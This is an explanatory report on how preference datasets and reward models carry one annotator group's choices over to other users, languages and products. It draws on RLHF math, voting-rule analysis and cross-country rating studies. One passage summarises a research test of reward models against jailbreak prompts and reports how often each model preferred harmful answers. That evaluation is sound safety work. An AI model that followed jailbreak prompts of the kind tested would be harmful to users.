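# Reusing one preference dataset across many deployments, user groups and purposes

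## What is a preference dataset, and why is it reused?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. Each record is called a comparison. The annotator may be a paid contractor, a volunteer, someone using a chatbot, or another AI model. Developers train language models on comparisons because a model trained only on web text has only learned to continue text, and no formula captures what makes an answer good. Researchers first applied the technique to simulated robots and Atari games, then to summarising text and, with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, to nearly every kind of request.

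Collecting comparisons takes hours of human work, so developers often reuse a dataset gathered from one group of people, in one language and for one product to train models that serve other people. In this report, the source is the people, language or task the data came from, and the target is the people, language or task the new model will serve. How well the data work for the target depends partly on how training uses the comparisons.

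### From a choice to a model

Suppose a user asks for an email turning down a job offer. A language model writes two responses. Response A is three plain sentences, and response B is longer and apologises twice. An annotator picks A. The dataset now holds the prompt, both responses and the choice. It usually doesn't include the reason for the choice, and often doesn't describe the annotator or the instructions that applied that day. Factors like these, which affect a choice but aren't recorded, are called hidden context.

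No dataset covers every answer a model might give, so the next step is usually to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT's reward model from GPT-3 by replacing the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

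The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices. With x for the prompt and r for the score,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores to shrink the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L)),

averaged over the dataset, where W is the answer the annotator chose and L the one they passed over. A reward model that already puts W one point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that comparison. One that puts L a point ahead incurs 1.31, and gets a larger correction. To get more out of each annotator's time, Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine answers, which yield between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt.

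This formula has two consequences for anyone using someone else's reward model. First, it uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so the scores can show which answer annotators would probably prefer, but not whether either is good. Second, it gives each answer a single score for everybody. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, A's best-fitting lead is 0.4 points, whether the annotators are split into two camps with firm preferences or are all nearly indifferent.

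The scores then steer another language model, the policy. The simplest way needs no further training: in best-of-n, the developer draws n answers from the policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, in InstructGPT's case) makes high-scoring answers likelier. Pushed too far, this process turns up answers that score well and are bad, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model π₀. They maximise the average of

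r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the policy and y its answer. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has an exact form. Define

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of q turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from q. The policy cannot affect β log Z(x), and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals q. The ideal policy is therefore the starting model, reweighted by the exponential of the score.

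If the starting model would never write an answer, the trained model won't either, however high the answer scores. A small β also magnifies scoring errors. At β = 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, a score advantage of 0.1 points multiplies one answer's odds against another by about 150 at the optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same algebra in reverse. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Since Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for one prompt, the Z(x) term cancels, and the loss becomes

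−log σ(β log[π(W|x) / π₀(W|x)] − β log[π(L|x) / π₀(L|x)]).

With DPO, the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents of six model families and found that several later projects had moved to DPO, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2. The Qwen 2 team still used a reward model, however. They first ran DPO on a ready-made dataset, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst of the policy's new answers, which formed new pairs.

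### Prompt shift, response shift and preference shift

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write a preference dataset as a sample from a product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers | prompt) × Pr(choice | prompt, two answers).

Often a person writes the prompt, language models write the answers, and the same person or someone else chooses between them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, OpenAI's models wrote the answers, and contractors chose between them. Most of the customers had been admitted from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

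A target can differ from the source in any of these factors. Prompt shift is a difference in what people ask. For example, a firm collects comparisons from office workers who want emails and summaries, and an advice line for farmers then uses the model for questions about potato blight. Response shift is a difference in the answers to be judged. Annotators may have compared two short answers, one of them plainly wrong, while the reward model now has to rank two long, fluent, mostly correct ones. Preference shift is a difference in which answer people choose when the prompt and the answers stay the same. For example, readers in one country prefer the franker of two notes declining a wedding invitation, while readers in another find it rude.

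These shifts also need different remedies. Under pure prompt shift or response shift, the existing choices still match the target group's preferences, but the dataset has too few comparisons near the cases that matter. The reward model has to extrapolate, so wider coverage would help. Under preference shift, some of the choices are wrong for the target group, and collecting more from the source group reinforces the wrong scores. A developer often cannot detect preference shift by reading the dataset, because the difference between the two groups lies in hidden context.

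Preference shift can occur within the same population. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. To anyone who pooled both sets of judgements without the instructions, people would seem to contradict themselves.

### Why developers borrow, and what they borrow

The first reason to reuse a preference dataset is the cost of collecting a new one. Early projects gathered between 50,000 and 200,000 pairs, according to Chalkidis, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2. OpenAI saved money by collecting only one contractor's label for most InstructGPT comparisons, although several labels per comparison would have revealed disagreement. Reuse also saves time. Meta started training its Llama 2 reward models on public datasets while its own annotations were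 still coming in, and then trained on a mixture of both. The public data came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Stanford and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

Preference data is much scarcer in languages other than English. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a volunteer effort with over 13,000 contributors and 35 languages, in which English made up half of the data, German 20% and Spanish 10%. The other 32 languages made up the remaining fifth. English comparisons are the obvious substitute for a developer working in one of those languages.

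Public preference datasets are also scarce. Of the six model families in Chalkidis's survey, only Anthropic's Claude had a published preference dataset, the Helpful and Harmless set, which many later projects have used. OpenAI had released two sets before InstructGPT. The other developers kept theirs private as a competitive asset, so researchers who can't afford annotation draw on the same few collections and often mix them. For instance, Skywork's 80K preference set was selected from public data, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025).

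The simplest way to reuse a preference dataset is to train a new model on it. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five public datasets by running DPO on each with the same training settings. TuluDPO, a general-purpose set, raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0 for a Llama model and from 56.6 to 59.6 for a Qwen model. The same comparisons can therefore help quite different models, but the effects can also differ between models. A set of coding comparisons raised both models' coding scores by about 12 points on one test, but the Llama model's score on ARC-C, a test of science questions, fell from 55.0 to 45.1 while the Qwen model's barely changed. The paper also combines selected pairs from all five sets into a new mixture that is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and performs better on key benchmarks.

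Developers also reuse finished reward models in new settings. To check their five datasets, Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair with FsfairX, a reward model that other researchers had trained on a mixture of preference data. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded choice only 70–80% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues treat the mismatches as a sign of poor data, which is plausible for pairs of near-identical answers. But some mismatches may reflect biases that FsfairX learned from its own training data. A second reward model gave similar results, so a bias unique to FsfairX is less likely, though the two models could share one. The experiments in *How Humans Help LLMs* rely even more on existing reward models, using them to supply the probability that one answer beats another, after calibrating them against half of the recorded choices.

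Finally, one reward model can be used to train the models behind many products. Ouyang and colleagues trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. OpenAI's customers then built products of their own choosing on the resulting models. The labellers did not know where an answer would appear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that applications carry different levels of risk and would probably need different rules on what to refuse.

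### Who did the choosing

The InstructGPT labellers are the best-documented group from the early years. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test partly measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers' own rankings, so the pool leaned towards OpenAI's judgement from the start. Only 19 labellers answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% (four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

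Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split them into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labellers whose choices were used in training. The loss is small, but all the groups had come through the same hiring process, so the test is weak evidence of how well the data would work for another population. Ouyang and colleagues limited their own claim, describing their models as aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

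Other datasets had quite different choosers. For OpenAI's earlier summarisation data, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a survey of 21 labellers who were more likely to be White and American. Anthropic did little formal screening of crowd workers for the Helpful and Harmless set, hoping for variety, but the workers were still largely White. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts agreement in that project at 63%. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its choices from Reddit users, while GPT-4 annotated UltraFeedback. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), drew on 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to follow their own opinion instead of a rubric.

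Someone reusing a dataset usually cannot find out even this much. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. For tasks from 2022 onwards, the papers reported annotators' country of residence in 14.7% of cases, gender in 8.3%, age in 7.3%, nationality in 2.9% and political orientation in 0.7%. Only about a seventh of those tasks were comparisons, so the figures describe reporting across the field more than preference data in particular. Reporting across the field may be even worse than these figures suggest, because the audit selected papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. Preference datasets seem to have the same gaps. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which relies on the unusually detailed annotator survey in the PRISM dataset, notes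 that public preference datasets rarely include anything similar.

### Human choices, AI judges and written principles now

People still make comparisons for the leading models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes professional workforces producing the data for the most popular ones. Users also contribute when ChatGPT shows them two answers and asks which is better, as it sometimes does. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presumes, without confirmation from OpenAI, that these clicks train later reward models. The clearest recent statement from a developer is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which lists "preference selection" among the jobs of crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It gives no numbers, so how much those choices affect the finished model is unknown.

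The share of training data collected from people has probably shrunk. Chalkidis found that Meta and Alibaba had come to use mostly model-generated data for training after the initial stage on web text, and that automatic checks now provided much of the feedback in mathematics and coding. The newest documents in the survey, for GPT-5 and Claude 4, do not specify whether or how human-collected data are used in training.

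Developers can also produce preference comparisons from written principles. *Living constitutions* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's 2023 "constitution" for Claude consisted of short rules, many of them in the form "please choose the response that is ...". An AI judge applied a rule to candidate responses and picked one, so each principle produced a set of comparisons labelled by a model instead of a human annotator. The January 2026 version is 79 pages long by the count in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026). It addresses Claude directly and explains broad values more than it lays down rules for choosing. According to Anthropic's system card, the later training of Claude Opus 5 aimed at the values in that constitution. That training uses human comparisons as one of several tools for reaching a standard the company wrote itself.

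The question of source and target remains when an AI model replaces the human annotator. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues that AI labelling shifts decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards the judge model and whoever writes its prompt. The judge has usually been through preference training itself, so its labels may reflect the choices of earlier annotators whom the new developer never hired and cannot identify.

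## What happens when one group's comparisons stand in for another's?

When a developer trains a model on one group's comparisons and deploys it to another group, the second group gets the answers that suited the first. A calculation with two groups and two answers shows how bad the mismatch can get.

### Two groups and two answers

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to lend money to a cousin. Answer x recommends a polite refusal, and answer y recommends lending the money and expecting nothing back. Each member of group A picks x 80% of the time, and each member of group B picks it 20% of the time. A developer collects comparisons without recording anyone's group, and A happens to supply 90% of them. Answer x then wins

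0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model fits this exactly by putting x ahead by ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05 points.

A second developer now uses the reward model in a product whose users are 90% group B. These users would choose x over y only 26% of the time, yet best-of-2 returns x whenever the policy produces one of each. If the policy produces x and y equally often, users see x 75% of the time with two draws and 94% with four, so adding draws makes the product worse for most of its users.

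Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't help. The standard error on the 74% falls from about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons to 0.14 with 100,000, but the estimate remains 48 points away from the figure the second developer needs. Testing on held-out comparisons from the same pool doesn't reveal the problem either. The reward model would predict 74% of those comparisons correctly, slightly better than the 72% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's reward models, but only 26% of the new users' choices.

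Reinforcement learning widens the gap. The ideal policy multiplies the starting odds by exp(1.05/β). With β = 0.5 and an even starting model, the odds become (0.74/0.26)², or about 8 to 1, so the policy writes x 89% of the time. The new users would have been better off with no preference training, because they would prefer the starting model's answer to the trained policy's 69% of the time when the two differed.

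A β of 0.5 is also mild by current standards. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001% in the policy's outputs. Slocum and colleagues propose a separate setting for diversity, which can bring the policy's proportions back to the annotators' own. That would help the minority among the source annotators, but the second developer's users would still get x 74% of the time.

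The result also depends on the starting model. If it already writes x 99% of the time, even a reward model trained on the new users' own choices would only bring x down to 92% at β = 0.5. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

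### Comparisons don't record how much people care

Even when the source and target groups are the same people, a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Suppose visitors ask a city's chatbot for the way to the station. One answer gives the quickest route, which has stairs, and the other gives a slightly longer route without them. For 80% of users, the quick route is worth 1.0 and the step-free route 0.9. The other 20% can't manage stairs, so the quick route is worth 0 to them and the step-free route 1.0. The step-free answer has the higher average value, 0.92 against 0.80, but if everyone picks the answer they value more, the quick route wins 80% of the comparisons. If a model that starts out giving both answers equally often is trained with β = 0.1 on a reward model fitted to these comparisons, it would end up giving the step-free route about once in a million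 answers. A disability charity that reused this reward model would get a chatbot that directs its users to the route with stairs.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, because most of the customers giving feedback are well off. They also prove that no learning method can always recover the average value people place on an answer from such choices. Their proof needs only two answers, a and b. Everyone values a at 0. In one population, half the people value b at 3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In another, half value b at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Half of each population picks b, so the two datasets are identical and any method must get the average wrong for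 at least one population. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the result to people who choose noisily, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Noisy choices do carry some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, however, because people choose more consistently the more they care. Suppose a user who values one answer g more than another picks it with probability σ(k × g), where k measures how decisive people are. In the station example, the quick route wins 47% of comparisons at k = 1, so the reward model gets the ranking right. At k = 10, the quick route wins 58%, and the ranking is wrong again.

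Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get when values run from 0 to 1. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee more than about 2/k of the best achievable average value once k is large. At k = 10 that is a fifth, and ordinary reward learning with no penalty for leaving the starting model has a weaker guarantee, between a twenty-fifth and a fifth. These are worst cases, in which a small minority cares intensely and the majority hardly cares, and typical losses may be much smaller.

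Developers could ask annotators directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that fixing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly 100% of comparisons. They collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much annotators would pay to get the better answer, which took 6–10% longer per item than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, though the test somewhat favoured the first model because it had trained on the same kind of number. The payments were also hypothetical, and the proposed calibration divides each annotator's amounts by their own standard deviation, which removes differences in scale between annotators. The data are therefore evidence of which improvements matter most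 to a given person, but much weaker evidence that one person has more at stake than another.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Any single score for a mixed group has to combine conflicting choices somehow, and developers rarely pick the rule deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule associated with Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted it in the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating an answer drawn from the pool of candidate responses:

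Borda(a) = average over z in the pool of P(a preferred to z),

where an answer drawn against itself counts as a half.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Take one prompt, assume unlimited comparisons, and let every answer have its own freely adjustable score. At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

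average over z of σ(r(a) − r(z)) = Borda(a).

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for a. It is the same function of the score for every answer and always rises with the score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

With only two answers, the Borda winner is whichever wins the majority of choices. With three or more, the ranking of two answers can depend on which others are in the pool. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values c at 2. So 60% of people prefer a to either alternative, and 90% prefer b to c. If the pool holds only a and b, a ranks first, with a Borda count of 0.55 to b's 0.45. Adding c changes the counts to 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c. This puts b first, although nobody's values have changed and a has by far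 the highest average value. If a and b are equally common, the switch happens once c makes up more than a quarter of the pool.

When two answers are nearly tied, a small change in the pool of answers can reverse their order. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which raising a third answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data. They prove that DPO depends on the pool in the same way.

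A developer who reuses another developer's comparisons relies on that developer's pool of answers as well as its annotators. A difference between the source and target pools, called response shift, can put the wrong answer first even if both groups of users have identical preferences. Language models also often repeat an answer in slightly different words, and Procaccia and colleagues show that adding these near-copies to the pool can change the scores of unrelated answers. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

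Gölz and colleagues find another danger when the pool of compared responses differs greatly from what the starting model writes. In their example, most comparisons involve an answer c that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the rare ones between a and b. But the policy is held close to the starting model, so it can really only choose between a and b. Its share of the best achievable value can then shrink exponentially as people become more decisive. This mismatch seems especially likely with an old public dataset, whose responses came from models that the new developer doesn't use.

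Borda count also favours compromise answers. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning valued each of four answers. When the groups were pooled in equal shares, Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although every group ranked it only second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average value. Whether compromise is a fault depends on the product. A public information service might want the answer that fewest people object to, but someone asking for a short story probably doesn't.

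Seemingly minor data processing can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce several labels on a pair to a majority vote before training. This turns Borda count into the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. In the example with a, b and c, the Copeland rule ranks a first again.

Real reward models only approximate any of these rules, because one set of weights produces every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

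### A spread of scores instead of one number

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for a bell curve. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In the bell-curve version, the chance that a beats b is the chance that a random draw from a's curve exceeds one from b's:

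P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts both outputs to fit the recorded choices. The model can learn a spread from simple choices because some patterns don't fit a single score. An answer that beats strong and weak rivals alike about 60% of the time, for example, probably divides opinion.

The statistic r² summarises a whole dataset. It is the variance of the average scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average spread. A low r² means that much of the variation in scores comes from something other than the answer.

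The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could guess from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. They then trained reward models from Llama-2-7B. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. For the ten-score version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, but the ten-score version's 0.63 on unmixed data would have raised suspicion of mixing in the bell-curve version, so r² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same method.

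The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one. The cautious variants rated an answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of its average.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
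|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, average | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when judged by their averages. Caution worked because a harmful answer scored well by one standard and badly by the other, and the researchers wanted the second to take priority. Cautious scoring would favour the step-free route in the station example, but in other cases it could let a small group block answers that most people like.

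A wide spread doesn't show why people disagree. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous choices on any one pair can't show whether people waver, fall into lasting camps, or have no preference but had to pick something. Asking the same annotator twice can identify the camps. In the example of the cousin's loan, two random annotators disagree 38% of the time, but one annotator asked twice changes their answer only 32% of the time. If everyone were alike, both figures would be 38%. The method assumes that people don't simply remember their first answer, and Saravanan and colleagues have tested it only on simulated data. Letting annotators abstain would identify those with no preference.

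Since each answer gets its own separate distribution, the model also doesn't capture whether the people who dislike one answer are the same people who dislike another. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, instead learn a set of reward functions, each meant to fit one group across all answers, without needing group labels. They accept that losing this information matters less for single chatbot replies than for long sequences of actions.

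Newer reward models can represent opposing camps of annotators more directly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports score distributions with several peaks, which appear more often on examples where human annotators disagree strongly. But such models can detect disagreement only among the people who supplied the comparisons. If group B had supplied none of the comparisons about the loan, the spread of scores would reflect only differences among A's members, and the reward model would look more certain while being just as wrong for B.

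### When the groups agree

None of this matters much where people agree. If both groups picked x 80% of the time, it would win 80% of comparisons whoever did the labelling. In general, x's share differs between source and target by

(A's share of the source − A's share of the target) × (A's rate of picking x − B's rate).

In the loan example, x's win rate differs between the source and the target by 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 points. If group B picked x 60% of the time instead of 20%, x would win 78% of comparisons in the source and 62% in the target, so the borrowed reward model would still rank the answers correctly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by their average value if people's values vary around that average independently and in the same way for every answer.

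The harm depends on how much people disagree, which is hard to measure. Across 1,519 Pew survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the pool could alter the Borda ranking in 20% of them and the top choice in 9%. The analysis divided people only by political leaning, so it would miss disagreements within each party. Its results also may not carry over to chatbot answers, which differ from survey options.

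Researchers also differ on why annotators disagree. Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data is random error, in which case following the majority is useful. Saravanan and colleagues cite research that often traces disagreement to vague tasks, differences of style and attitudes to refusals, which are more likely to differ between the group that supplied the comparisons and the group they stand in for. The share of disputed comparisons probably grows as models improve, because fewer pairs contain one right answer and one plainly wrong one. An overall agreement rate can also hide which topics are disputed. A developer's users might agree with the annotators on 95% of prompts, while the other 5% contain most of the questions about religion, family and politics.

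## How much do preferences differ between countries, and do datasets capture it?

Studies find that the chatbot answers people prefer differ between countries, but people within a country usually differ far more than the country averages do. Many preference datasets capture little of either kind of variation because the answers people chose between were too similar to reveal it.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey and then held about six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the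 participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep answers under 50 words so that length wouldn't decide the ratings. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

In the survey, participants largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, where the average score was 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

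People's backgrounds partly predicted what they asked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic. About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for example, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans. Still, people with very different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. One cluster of messages asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Even within such clusters, people preferred different answers, so differences in what people asked can't explain all of the disagreement.

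The ranking of the 21 models also depended on who was sampled. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret, because random samples of 100 people also reshuffled the top ten models, and each region supplied only a fraction of the 1,246 participants in this analysis. Rankings also changed with the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics and much less well in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Part of a regional shift may therefore come from what people in that region chose to discuss.

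Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens within a single country, the US, when a small panel picks one model for everybody. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people from a sample matched to the US census, found each panel's favourite model, and checked how well it suited other Americans. Smaller panels more often chose a worse model. Panels of 100 men served the population less well than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White people seemed to do better than mixed ones for the population as a whole but worse for non-White people, a loss that doesn't show in the overall average. No model pleased a majority. The most popular one won 45% of the time against three randomly chosen rivals, where chance would give 25%.

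### Two dimensions of value in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey that measured values more directly. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Researchers at Meta prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", with four answers to each. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite answer to each. Participants read everything in their country's language, except in India, where half used English and half Hindi.

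For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride) to secular-rational values, which put more weight on reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values such as autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. The two dimensions explain over 70% of the variation between countries in that survey, according to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026).

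Two of the four answers leaned towards opposite ends of the dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, with sizeable groups towards every corner. The five distributions looked very similar, even though the same dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. The Meta researchers suggest this is because the survey covers God, abortion and national pride, while the prompts here were requests for travel tips and wedding toasts.

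The spread within each country is weaker evidence of differing values than it looks, because the main analysis dropped every choice of the default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time. About 14 of the 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so a typical American's scores rest on five or six choices, or about three per dimension. On each dimension, someone picking at random among the three remaining answers would score above the midpoint 37% of the time, below it 37% and exactly on it 26%. A country of such people would also cluster in the middle, with 14% in each corner. Some of the spread surely reflects real values, but finding out how much would require giving the same people the same prompts twice.

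The survey's clearest national difference is in the choices that the main analysis left out. Respondents chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. With 3,000 people per country, sampling error can't explain the 26-point gap between the United States and India. Llama's usual way of answering suited Americans better than Indians, but the cause could be tone, translation, familiarity with chatbots or values that the two dimensions don't capture.

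### Ratings of safety and offensiveness

Researchers have more cross-country data on whether people find a text safe or offensive than on which of two answers they prefer. The safety and offensiveness ratings are still relevant because developers use similar judgements to teach models what to refuse.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. In the first part, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most annotation projects. In the second part, 123 American raters each judged 350 conversations, and the researchers discarded the work of 19 of them for poor quality. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports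 significant differences in such judgements between geographic regions and between annotation platforms. A gap between Indian and American raters may therefore partly reflect how each group was hired.

In the American part of DICES, the majority of raters disagreed with the in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority rated them safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Replacing expert labels with crowd labels could therefore substantially change what a model treats as safe, even within one country.

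*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers many more countries. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive English social media comments were. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 comments on a five-point scale, and every comment got at least three ratings from each region. They measured agreement within each region and between that region and the others, on a scale where 0 is roughly what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

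| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Arab Culture | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 |

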